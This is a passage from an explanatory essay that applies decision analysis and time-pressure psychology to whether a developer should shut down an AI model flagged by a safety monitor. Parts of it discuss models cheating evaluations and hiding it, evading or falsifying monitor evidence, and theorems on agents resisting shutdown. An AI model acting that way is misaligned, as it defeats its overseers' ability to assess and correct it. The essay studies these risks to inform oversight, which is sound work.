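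The estimates of harm are guesses too, and errors in them can matter just as much. If carrying on with a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%, and even the lower estimate of 3.1% justifies a shutdown. Calculating to a decimal place doesn't make these inputs more reliable, but the arithmetic is still useful because it shows which assumptions would have to change to reach a different decision. A developer that refuses to estimate and leaves the model running is still acting as though the probability were below the threshold.

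### If the worst case is a catastrophe

People who fear that an advanced model could kill millions may think that the 100 in the example is far too low. If the harm of a miss is set at a million instead, the threshold drops to 0.001%. With a base rate of 2%, a model that the monitor does not flag still has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, which is hundreds of times the threshold. The developer would therefore have to stop every model, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Someone who accepts these numbers has an argument against building such models at all, which is a much larger claim than saying that one alarm justifies a shutdown.

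The precautionary principle, the best-known approach to serious but uncertain dangers, has weaker and stronger versions. According to the Rio Declaration, adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. A developer that followed Rio would need to weigh the cost of a shutdown. Under Wingspread, it would have to show that the model was safe to run, which it could hardly do within 48 hours.

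Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger and ignore the others. They may also dwell on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

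Shutdowns create risks too. Perez gives the example of chemical plants and similar facilities, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of dangerous material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut them down in a set order. Likewise, abruptly stopping an AI agent halfway through rewriting a company's database could leave the database unusable. If risks like this raised the harm from the shutdown in the invented case from 10 to 25, the threshold would rise to 25%, and the alarm, at 24.6%, would not quite justify stopping the model.

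The comparison must also include the chance that a shutdown causes a catastrophe. Suppose a developer fears a disaster that would do a million units of harm, and stopping the model would raise the chance of an equally bad disaster by one in 100,000, perhaps because the model is helping to defend a hospital network. That increase would double the expected harm of the shutdown from 10 to 20. Before a release, though, the two risks are unlikely to be equal. Few people depend on the model yet, so a shutdown could lead to disaster only through a long chain of events, while a dangerous model with internet access could do harm much more directly.

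Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports special measures against worst-case scenarios, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count, even when it is unlikely. Politicians may also delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that governments have an international duty to regulate AI, uses these views to answer critics who cite Sunstein against precautionary regulation. It notes that he accepts "a large margin of safety" when nobody can put a probability on a potential catastrophe, as long as regulators choose the least costly way of achieving their aim.

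This is a better guide than either the strong precautionary principle or a demand for proof of danger. A possible catastrophe should lower the threshold, sometimes greatly, but the developer still needs some reason to believe that this model could cause it and that a shutdown would prevent it. Even a possible catastrophe does not justify a full shutdown if a milder step would protect people equally well. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends giving something up now to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, when the size and likelihood of that harm are unknown. A temporary hold can preserve that option.

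### If the model can influence the evidence

Bayes' rule works with whatever evidence it is given, and a capable model may be able to influence that evidence. Perez considers this one of the main differences between AI agents and older machines. A train is slow to stop, but it cannot falsify the records that would persuade someone to stop it. Perez cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it.

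In the invented case, suppose dangerous models could hide their behaviour, so that the monitor flagged 20% of them instead of 80%. If the monitor didn't flag a model, the probability that the model was dangerous would fall only from 2% to 1.7%, so a clean result would offer little reassurance. An alarm would also be weaker evidence than before, because the monitor would still flag 5% of safe models. Only 7.5% of flagged models would be dangerous, which is below the 10% threshold. If a model can hide from a monitor, the developer therefore needs better evidence, and taking every alarm more seriously would not make up for the monitor's weakness.

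A model could also distort the evidence to make itself look unsafe. Perez describes theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing their shutdown button, and in some cases will try to get someone to press it. The theorems apply to idealized agents and don't show that any current model behaves this way, but they are a reason not to assume that a manipulative model would always try to look safe.

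Suspicion alone is not enough to justify a shutdown. Engineers should compare how likely each test result would be if the model were safe with how likely it would be if the model were dangerous, allowing for what a dangerous model could conceal. If they instead treat an alarm as proof of danger and a clean result as proof that the model is hiding something, no result could change their minds and there would be no reason to test the model.

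The model in the invented case did not report that it had opened files outside its folder. This omission is weak evidence of disobedience, because a disobedient model might hide what it had done, but a model that never received the instruction would have had no reason to mention it. The saved configuration of the flagged runs is much better evidence, provided the model had no access to the computer that stored it. If it shows that the instruction was missing, the main reason for suspicion disappears. If it shows that the model received the instruction, a configuration error can no longer explain the alarm, and the probability of danger rises well above 24.6%.

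## Waiting for more evidence when time is short

In the invented case, the model has a 24.6% chance of being dangerous after the monitor raises an alarm. This is above the 10% threshold, so shutting the model down is better than letting it run. But the developer could also run another test and decide when the result comes in.

The value of information is how much running another test first would reduce the expected loss from a decision. A test has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the engineers have a one-hour check that dangerous models fail 60% of the time and safe ones 30%. If the model fails, the developer will shut it down, as already planned. If the model passes, the probability of danger falls to 15.7%, which is still above the threshold, so the developer will shut it down in that case too, and the check on its own has no value.

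In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard explained how to calculate what information is worth before gathering it. He imagined a clairvoyant who always gives the right answer. No real test can be worth more than that answer. A clairvoyant would let the AI developer shut the model down only if it was dangerous, which would cut the expected loss from 10 to about 2.5. So no test of this model, however thorough, can be worth more than about 7.5.

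The 1966 paper also shows that the usefulness of resolving an uncertainty doesn't depend only on its size. In its example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. The rivals' lowest bid could fall anywhere in a range twice as wide as the range for the company's own cost. Learning that bid would add 27 times as much to the company's expected profit as learning the cost, because the company would then know exactly how low to go to win. Similarly, engineers investigating a flagged model may have no idea how it learned to ignore a limit, but finding out could take months and would not help them decide on Tuesday. Finding out whether the flagged runs included the instruction would help immediately.

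### What a 12-hour test is worth

The careful rerun would take a day. Suppose the engineers can prepare a shorter test that takes 12 hours, costs almost nothing to run, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer will shut the model down if the test flags it and carry on otherwise. The table shows how this plan would turn out for 650 models that, like this one, have already set off the monitor.

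| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model, developer shuts it down | 144 | 49 | 74.6% | 193 × 10 = 1,930 |
| Test clears the model, developer carries on | 16 | 441 | 3.5% | 16 × 100 = 1,600 |
| All flagged models | 160 | 490 | 24.6% | 3,530 |

The average loss is 3,530 / 650, or 5.4 per model, compared with 10 for an immediate shutdown. If no harm can occur during the 12 hours, the test reduces the average loss by 4.6, so the developer should run it only if doing so adds no more than that.

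The calculation assumes that the test and the monitor make their mistakes independently, so the engineers must not copy a possibly faulty configuration into the new test.

### If the model can do harm during the test

A dangerous model might do its harm before the test is finished. If it breaks into another company's systems in the tenth hour, the developer suffers the loss of 100 and still has to shut the model down when the result arrives. The delay makes no difference for the 16 dangerous models that the test would clear, since the developer would have let them do their harm later anyway. It matters for the 144 that the test would catch. If h is the chance that a dangerous model does its harm during the test, the expected cost of testing first is

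5.4 + h × (144 / 650) × 100

This reaches 10 when h is about 21%. Above that, an immediate shutdown is better than testing while the model runs freely. If h is 30%, for instance, the loss from testing first is 12.1.

A hold can make the test worthwhile again. Suppose the developer cuts the model off from the internet and the company's code for 12 hours. This slows work, a loss of 2, but reduces the chance of harm during the test from 30% to 1.5%. Holding and testing then has an expected loss of 7.8, which is lower than that of any other option.

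| Choice | Expected cost | Possible within six hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without testing | 24.6 | Yes |
| Test without a hold | 12.1 | No |
| Shut down at once | 10 | Yes |
| Hold and test | 7.8 | No |

If the hold reduced the chance of harm only to 15%, however, holding and testing would have an expected loss of 10.8, and an immediate shutdown would be the better choice. The developer should therefore check that the restriction works before relying on it.

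### How a deadline makes drastic action rational

Now suppose that a regulator gives the developer six hours to either shut the model down or let it run. The regulator won't accept a hold, and the 12-hour test can't finish in time. Letting the model run carries a loss of 24.6, compared with 10 for shutting it down, so the developer should shut it down.

The evidence is the same, but the deadline has changed the best choice from a mild response to a drastic one. Given the options left, the developer has not misjudged the situation or overreacted. An outsider therefore can't conclude that pressure clouded a company's judgment just because it stopped a model under a short deadline.

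The deadline still raises the developer's expected loss from 7.8 to 10. Six more hours and permission for a hold would therefore be worth up to 2.2 units to the developer. The regulator should also ask whether requiring an answer after six hours prevents more than 2.2 units of harm that a hold would not prevent. If it doesn't, the deadline is too short, and the regulator is responsible for the unnecessary part of the disruption.

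A deadline can also make inaction rational. If the alarm had left only a 5% chance of danger, the expected loss would be about 4 from holding and testing, 5 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down. With no time to test, the developer should let the model run, even though it would have preferred to investigate. Given these losses, holding and testing is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 4% and 36%. If a deadline rules it out, shutting down is the better choice above 10% and carrying on is better below that.

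All this applies only to deadlines the developer can't move, unlike the Thursday launch.

### How much evidence to demand as time runs out

An investigation's results usually come in one at a time, and after each one the engineers have to decide whether to shut down the model, clear it or keep testing. Statisticians call this sequential testing. In the classic method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the investigator sets an upper and a lower limit in advance, updates the probability after each result and stops testing when the probability crosses either limit.

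The one-hour check was worthless on its own, but repeating it can make it useful. Dangerous models are twice as likely to fail it as safe ones, so each failure doubles the odds of danger, while each pass cuts them to four-sevenths. Starting from 24.6%, two failures raise the probability of danger to 56.6%, and two passes lower it to 9.6%, just below the threshold, so the developer would then let the model run. A weak check may therefore be worth starting if there is time to repeat it and the repetitions don't all share the same flaw.

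When there is no deadline and every observation carries the same penalty, Wald's limits stay fixed. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied decisions with a deadline whose exact time is unknown. In their model, someone has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a small amount for each observation. Missing the deadline carries a penalty of at least 0.5, the average penalty for guessing when the evidence is evenly balanced. Frazier and Yu proved that the two limits should move toward each other over time and eventually meet.

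At the last moment before the deadline, any answer is at least as good as none, so the investigator should choose the more likely hypothesis, however weak the evidence. One step earlier, another observation is worth the wait only if the evidence is almost evenly balanced, because otherwise a single result is unlikely to change the answer. With more time left, a longer series of observations could overturn a stronger initial impression, so the investigator should also keep gathering evidence when the probabilities are further from even.

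The same narrowing occurs in the invented case. With time for a hold and a test, the developer should investigate at any probability between about 4% and 36%. Once that time has run out, the two limits meet at 10%. In Frazier and Yu's model they meet at 50%, because both kinds of error are equally bad. Since the limits move toward each other, the developer should demand less evidence as the deadline approaches, both to clear a model and to stop one.

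Frazier and Yu also simulated the best policy for telling apart two sources of yes-or-no results, one that gave a "yes" 45% of the time and one that did so 55% of the time. The limits narrowed earlier when the timing of the deadline was less certain, because the deadline might come sooner than expected. This matters for AI hazards because a developer rarely knows when a dangerous model will cause harm. A much higher penalty for missing the deadline also made the limits narrow earlier, but the shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty. In these simulations the deadline seldom came much before its average time, so even a very high penalty left some time to gather evidence.

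The result depends on two conditions that can fail in practice. First, missing the deadline must be at least as bad as guessing. Otherwise, the investigator may do better to let the deadline pass, as the developer should with the Thursday launch. Second, the deadline must become more likely to fall soon as time passes. This fails if an official will either order a decision tonight or leave the matter until next month. If tonight passes without an order, the pressure eases and the developer can go back to demanding stronger evidence. Frazier and Yu also assume that the investigator knows how likely the deadline is to fall at each time, but such estimates are guesses for a hazard that has never occurred.

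Demanding less evidence over time makes sense when waiting is harmful. If waiting does no harm until a fixed deadline, it may be best to use all the time available. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test that must keep false alarms below a set rate and counts a detection only if it comes by the deadline. The best such test is the one an investigator would design for the full set of data, and it can end early only if the results so far make the final verdict sufficiently likely. If a single measurement can be arbitrarily large, later measurements could always reverse the verdict, so the test can't reject its starting assumption before the deadline. An effective hold reduces the harm of waiting, which brings the developer closer to the case where it is best to use all the time available. Without a hold, the danger continues while the engineers collect data, so the falling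 limits are the better guide.

### Two faults that look alike

Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, studied the choice between investigating and acting in a simulated chemical plant. The operator learns that one group of sensors has stopped giving new readings. The network link that carries the readings may have failed, or the module that digitizes them may have frozen. The symptoms are identical because the control system keeps using the old readings in both cases. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. If the operator chooses the wrong repair, the plant continues to run on outdated readings and may drift toward a "trip", an automatic protective shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time, but the operator doesn't know how long the plant has before it trips.

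The simulation used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer model of a chemical plant, and added a control network and a set of repair tools. It produced 9,908 decision points from 1,990 faults and disturbances. At each decision point, the program saved the state of the plant, tried every available action from that state, and recorded the total penalty over the next three hours. A trip added 100 points, a repair 2 and a link trace 0.2. The natural set of incidents had an ordinary mix of faults, and every sensor link had a backup. The stress set had more of the difficult cases, and about half of its incidents had no backup.

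Ruzbahani scored the actions with the true fault already set in the simulation, and gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% of decisions in the natural set and 1.3% in the stress set. The method almost guaranteed this result. If the link has failed, the score for repairing it already reflects that the repair works, so tracing the link first only adds two minutes and a small fee. The operator, however, doesn't know which repair will score well.

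The invented AI case shows the same effect. If the model is dangerous, an immediate shutdown leads to a loss of 10, and testing first leads to an average loss of 19 because the test misses one dangerous model in ten. If the model is safe, carrying on leads to no loss, and testing first leads to an average loss of 1 because the test sometimes causes a needless shutdown. Either way, testing looks worse than the right action. But if the developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, and the model can do no harm during the test, testing is the best choice, with an average loss of 5.4. A reviewer who already knows what was wrong with the model can easily dismiss a well-timed test as a waste of 12 hours.

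To remove this bias, Ruzbahani ran each incident involving the two look-alike faults a second time, with the other fault present but the operator's earlier actions and observations unchanged. Each action's score was then the average of its scores under the two faults, weighted by how likely each fault was given the operator's evidence. Gathering evidence now came out best in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions in the natural set. In the stress set, it was best in 33.1% of the ambiguous decisions without a backup and 12.5% of those with one. The earlier figures of 1.1% and 1.3% cover all decisions, so they aren't directly comparable. But when ambiguous decisions alone were scored with the fault known, gathering was still best in only 1.6% of those in the natural set and 1.8% of those in the stress set without a backup.

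The backup matters because switching to it takes little effort and can be reversed. The switch restores fresh readings if the link has failed, and if the readings stay frozen, the operator knows that the module is at fault. It therefore protects the plant and provides evidence about the cause. A hold on an AI model similarly protects people, but it usually reveals less about the cause, so the developer still needs the test.

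Gathering evidence was not the best choice in most of the ambiguous decisions. The alternatives included waiting, so this result doesn't show that the operator should usually have rushed into a repair. In the ambiguous natural decisions, waiting was among the best choices 44.5% of the time, and repairing the link or module was among them 11.9% of the time.

The two scoring methods also led to different decisions when Ruzbahani used them to train a program to choose actions. He measured each program's regret, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the best available one. On the stress set, the program trained on scores that treated the fault as uncertain had 11% less regret than the one trained on scores that assumed the fault was known. It had 27% less on the ambiguous stress decisions without a backup. On the natural set, the two performed about the same.

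Every program in the study made the opposite mistake, gathering evidence more often than was best. This usually did little harm, but in 75 of the stress-set test decisions, acting directly was better by at least 10 points. The best program still chose to gather evidence in 47% of these, and one neural network did so in 88%. A fixed rule of always acting directly made the right choice between gathering and acting in 86% of the stress-set test decisions, more often than any trained program. But its regret was more than three times that of the best program, because its few mistakes were serious.

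Ruzbahani also trained a program using scores calculated as if the likelier fault were certain. It did worse than one trained with the true fault known, although the difference was not statistically clear under a second scoring method. Similarly, if the engineers in the invented case treat a configuration error as established because it is the likelier explanation, they will see no reason to run the test that could prove them wrong.

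The percentages are weak evidence of how often an AI developer should investigate before acting. Everything in the study was simulated, and Ruzbahani chose the costs and timings without calibrating them to a real plant. The uncertain scores cover only one pair of faults. They are also calculated on the assumption that the program has the true reliability of each piece of evidence, and that after the first action the operator follows a fixed plan that ignores some kinds of evidence. Nobody in the simulation forges or hides evidence, which a capable AI model might do. A shutdown is also the disaster in the plant, whereas it is the precaution in the AI case. The study better supports a lesson about method, which is that a score calculated as if the answer were already known can't measure the value of investigating.

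### Stopping, continuing and keeping the choice open

A developer can usually restart a model it has stopped, but it can't undo an attack on another company. Economists have studied this asymmetry since the 1970s, at first in decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step. The extra value of waiting that comes from being able to use what one learns is called quasi-option value, or often just option value.

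Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain the idea with a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value*. Suppose, for example, that draining a wetland would earn 10 this year. From next year on, the drained land will bring either a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal probability, for an average gain of 10. Draining now is therefore worth 20. A planner who ignores the chance to learn values waiting at only 10, the average gain from draining next year. But if the planner will know the outcome by then, they can leave the wetland undrained if draining would bring a loss. Waiting is then worth half of 60, or 30, which is more than draining now. The option value is 30 minus 10, or 20.

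Option value doesn't always justify waiting. If draining the wetland earned 25 this year, draining now would be worth 35 and be the better choice, even though nobody could reverse it. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility does not rule out an action but reduces its benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

Before a release, option value usually favours stopping a model over letting it run freely. The earlier calculation charged the full 10 for a shutdown, as though the model would stay off for days whatever the engineers learned. But the developer could stop every copy before the six hours are up, run the 12-hour test on a single sealed copy and restart the others if it passes. Suppose that the first 12 hours and the restart cost 4, and that the other 6 is lost only if the model stays off. The expected cost is then

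4 + (193 / 650) × 6 + (16 / 650) × 100 ≈ 8.2

This is 1.8 less than a shutdown with no chance of an early restart. If the regulator allows a restart, the six-hour deadline therefore adds only about 0.5 to the loss from holding and testing, instead of 2.2. Deleting the weights would rule out a restart.

Option value can also favour continuing. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, just like the losses it is meant to prevent. A fishing fleet, for example, may have little other use once someone has paid for it. If an abrupt stop would ruin a database, it may be better to let the model finish its work under close supervision. The decision depends on which choice would be harder to reverse and how much the developer is likely to learn before it has to choose.

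The case for waiting also depends on how the developer can learn more. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without taking the irreversible step and information that comes only from taking it. People can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest, so the chance to do that research favours waiting. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, which favours some drilling. Similarly, engineers have to run a model to see how it behaves in a new test.

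This is a reason to run only as much of the model as the test requires. One sealed copy may show whether a model ignores its instructions, just as a few exploratory wells may show whether a field contains oil. If the dangerous behaviour appears only when the model has real internet access, a sealed copy may reveal too little. The engineers would then learn more by letting the model run as before, but this would also increase the danger they are trying to measure.

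The developer should not count option value twice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that in a choice between full development and none, option value is distinct from the value of information but can't exceed it. Fisher and Hanemann add that option value is not a separate benefit when the analysis already accounts for future learning. The 8.2 above already includes the benefit of testing the model and restarting it if it passes. Adding another allowance because harm is irreversible and a shutdown isn't would exaggerate the case for stopping.

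## What time pressure does to judgement

In the invented case, a six-hour limit made an immediate shutdown the best choice the developer had left. That calculation took for granted that people with six hours weigh the evidence as well as people with six days. If they don't, a short deadline could also push them into overreacting. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. People under time pressure look at less information.
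2. Because they look at less, vivid warnings carry more weight with them.
3. They therefore choose more drastic action.
4. They go further than the lost time justifies.

The fourth premise matters because the first three could also be true of a developer that responds sensibly to having less time.

### Less searching, earlier closure

The first premise, that people take in less information under time pressure, has good support. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, a preregistered study, had participants play games about dividing money with another person. In the simpler game, those who had to hurry answered in about 1.1 seconds instead of 2.2 and sampled 1.39 pieces of information per choice instead of 2.17. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked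 the eyes of 26 students as they chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble. With a one-second limit, their eyes rested on the options about five times per choice, compared with almost ten times without a limit.

Time pressure also makes people settle on an answer sooner. *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) explains this by the need for closure, the wish for a definite answer, which time pressure strengthens. People "seize" on early information that supplies an answer, then "freeze" on that answer and ignore later information. In one experiment the paper reviews, participants judged a job candidate after learning favourable and unfavourable facts in different orders. Those who had to hurry relied more on what they learned first.

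Early closure can lead to either decision, depending on what the engineers hear first. They may shut the model down and ignore the configuration file if they first hear that the model broke its limits, or clear it just as quickly if a colleague first tells them that someone set the test up badly.

Fast decisions are also less accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) modelled this trade-off for cases where every second of thought costs money. They predicted that people would choose faster and less consistently as the cost rose, and designed a lottery experiment to test this. Losing money with each second resembles the growing harm from a dangerous model left running more closely than a fixed deadline does. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found that people with a seven-second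 limit chose more erratically than people who had to wait before answering.

Random errors can look like a bias towards drastic action. Suppose a company receives 100 alarms, and only 20 justify a shutdown. If haste makes its staff pick the wrong option one time in ten, whichever option is right, they will stop eight models they should have left running and leave two running that they should have stopped. An outsider might see four overreactions for every underreaction and suspect a bias, even though the staff's error rate is the same in both cases.

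### Do vivid warnings gain weight?

The second premise is less certain. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing a car gave more weight to negative information and less to positive information when they had less time. This supports the idea that hurried people pay more attention to bad news, but it is weaker evidence about vivid bad news, because a car's drawbacks are not very vivid.

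Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested more upsetting outcomes in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* They asked 153 Belgian students to choose between drugs with different side effects, such as hallucinations or memory loss, and between losses of money. To make the two kinds of choice comparable, the researchers first asked each student how much they would pay to avoid each side effect. A student who would pay €40 to avoid insomnia might later face a 10% chance of insomnia in one choice and a 10% chance of losing €40 in another.

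When the possible losses were money, most students weighed how large each loss was against how likely it was. When the possible outcomes were side effects, most seemed to ignore the probabilities and avoid whichever side effect upset them more. Time pressure did not make this more common. About 62% of students did it without time pressure, and about 61% did it with time pressure.

The pressure in this experiment was mild. Philips and colleagues only told one group to answer as fast as possible, which cut the typical time from 4.8 seconds to 3.0, and this group did not report more stress than the other. A strict limit might have had a larger effect. But a frightening transcript of a model's actions could lead people to neglect probability even when they have a week to think, and extending the deadline would not fix that. Someone would also have to make sure they consider the 24.6% chance of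 danger.

### Certain losses and gambles

A developer that shuts down its model accepts a sure loss to avoid the risk of a larger one. Researchers have studied similar choices with smaller stakes by asking people whether they would rather take a sure loss of money or risk losing more. If the third premise is right, people under time pressure should prefer the sure loss.

*Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) reports two experiments in which time pressure made people more likely to avoid risk when they faced losses. The first, also described in a 2011 working paper by Kocher and colleagues, gave 176 students in Amsterdam either four seconds or a minute for each choice. One choice was between losing €10 for certain and taking a 50% chance of losing €20. When both options had the same average loss, students with four seconds chose the certain loss 60% of the time, compared with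 47% for those with a minute. Time pressure had no such effect on gains. Students preferred a certain gain to a gamble 72% of the time under pressure and 74% of the time without it. The analysis left out the few students who missed the limit, which could skew the comparison if slow deciders differ from fast ones. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* examines this problem.

Wegier and Spaniol tested 40 students and got a similar result for losses. In a second experiment, 49 students learned the odds by trying out the options instead of reading a description, and time pressure made no difference to how often they gambled.

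Kirchler and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger group, about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants with a seven-second limit gambled on losses more often than participants who had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. In one of the four experiments, a third group had no time rules. It gambled on losses 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, compared with 40% for those who had to wait, so the difference seems to come from the forced wait, not the time pressure. If the same thing happened in an AI emergency, a compulsory pause would make people slightly more willing to accept the certain loss of a shutdown.

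Gong and colleagues studied how time pressure changes the effect of wording on choices. A student who started with 60 yuan, for example, chose between a gamble and a certain result, described as either keeping 15 yuan or losing 45. A one-second limit reduced gambling from 36% to 11% when the wording was "keep" and increased it from 49% to 85% when the wording was "lose". Hurried executives might likewise accept a shutdown described as keeping customers safe but reject the same shutdown described as losing the launch.

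These figures may be unreliable. The paper gives 49% as the rate of gambling on losses without pressure, but elsewhere it splits the same trials into two equal halves with rates of 57% and 69%, which can't average 49%. In a second experiment, with 24 students, pressure strengthened the effect of wording only in combination with the order in which the options appeared, not overall.

| Study | Time limit | Compared with | Gambled on losses without pressure | Gambled on losses under pressure |
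|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | 4 seconds | Up to a minute | 53% | 40% |
| Wegier and Spaniol | Based on each person's practice times | Low pressure | 38% | 32% |
| Kirchler and colleagues | 7 seconds | A forced wait | 46% | 53% |
| Gong and colleagues | 1 second | No limit | 49% | 85% |

Studies across the field disagree about whether time pressure makes people take more or fewer risks. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. In 61.5% of the results, time pressure made people take fewer risks, and in 38.5% it made them take more. Pressure was more likely to make people cautious when they faced losses, when they read about the risks instead of learning them by experience, when they made an actual choice instead of stating an attitude, and when the time limit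 was ambiguous.

An AI emergency would usually have all these features: the danger is a loss that engineers know mainly from reports, somebody has to choose, and nobody knows exactly when the hazard's deadline falls. The meta-analysis therefore gives the third premise some support, since a shutdown is the cautious option here. It doesn't show that any particular team will react this way. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a summary of the paper, adds that the response to losses varied with culture. Under pressure, people in countries such as India took more risks with losses, while people in countries such as the United States took fewer. The American group in Kirchler and colleagues' study was an exception, gambling on losses more often under pressure than after a forced wait.

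Most of these experiments used single choices, but a developer repeatedly decides whether to keep a model running. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* used a task closer to this. Participants pumped up a balloon on a screen and earned more with each pump, but lost that round's earnings if it burst. They stopped after an average of 7.9 pumps with no time limit and 5.7 with three seconds for each decision. Running out of time also ended the round, so some of the early stops may have been accidental. Other participants, who first had to think about how they might regret their choice, stopped after about 5.5 pumps with or without the time limit. A deadline may therefore add little caution when people are already thinking about what could go wrong.

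### Goalkeepers who dive

A shutdown is also an action, and people may prefer acting to doing nothing regardless of the risk. The best-known evidence for this action bias comes from football, where a goalkeeper facing a penalty has to choose a move before he can see clearly where the ball is going. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalties from top leagues and championships. The goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time, although almost three in ten penalties went to the middle of the goal. They saved about 13% of the penalties when they dived and a third when they stayed in the middle.

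Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the diving by how goalkeepers expect to feel afterwards. Diving is the norm, so a goalkeeper who lets in a goal feels worse if he stood still than if he dived. According to The Psychologist, 15 respondents to their survey of goalkeepers said their position would affect how bad they felt about a goal, and 11 of those 15 would feel worse if they had stayed in the middle.

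*Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyses the original penalties along with 1,043 from the German Bundesliga, and concludes that Bar-Eli and colleagues were wrong to say that goalkeepers dive too often. If goalkeepers began to stand still, kickers would aim for the corners and the advantage would disappear, though a single goalkeeper might still profit until kickers noticed. A more basic weakness is that the high success rate for staying in the middle rests on only 18 penalties, of which the goalkeepers saved six. Some of them may have stayed because they had read the kicker correctly.

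Other research has found omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could be fatal. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, although any number below 10 would save lives. Later researchers, including Connolly and Reb (2003), questioned how common this bias is.

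The two biases are compatible if people mainly want to avoid blame or regret for departing from what is normal. Goalkeepers normally dive, while parents of a healthy child may normally leave the child alone. AI developers usually carry on with a release, so the same motive would discourage a shutdown. If an accident like the Hugging Face attack has made stopping the expected response, that motive would encourage one. Action bias alone therefore doesn't predict which way a developer will err. Neither line of research compares people with more and less time to decide, so neither shows that deadlines strengthen the preference for action.

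### When experts meet something new

Unlike students choosing between gambles, firefighters and emergency doctors have experience to draw on, and they often decide well in seconds. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made and found that they seldom compared options. A commander typically recognized the situation as a familiar kind, thought of the usual response and imagined carrying it out. He went ahead if he saw no problem, and otherwise adjusted the plan or considered the next one that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

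In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire would normally make it. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He made a drastic but good decision on little evidence, without knowing what was wrong, because he could tell from experience that the fire didn't fit the pattern.

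Intuition of this sort is reliable only under two conditions, which Klein worked out with Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The situation must offer regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with good feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander attends hundreds of them and soon sees whether he was right.

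Decisions about shutting down an AI model meet neither condition well. Few people have made even one, and a sign of trouble in one model may not indicate trouble in the next. Feedback is also poor, since a developer that stops a model may never learn what it would have done. A capable model might also hide the cues an expert would look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, which describes a simulated AI crisis, warns that current crisis response models may not suit such fast-moving and ambiguous threats.

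Parts of such an incident can still be familiar. A security specialist may recognize an intrusion at once, whether a person or a model is behind it. But familiarity can also mislead: an engineer who has seen many configuration errors and no disobedient models will probably assume the flagged runs are another configuration error, and may leave a dangerous model running.

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), used a simulated crisis to test how security and emergency professionals respond to an unfamiliar AI threat (*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, 2025). According to the VCU Wilder School, where he works, almost 700 people took part, and the crisis was a foreign government's interference in an election in their country. In one version, human hackers carried out the attack; in another, the hackers had some help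 from AI; and in the last, Whyte told participants that an AI program was directing the whole operation.

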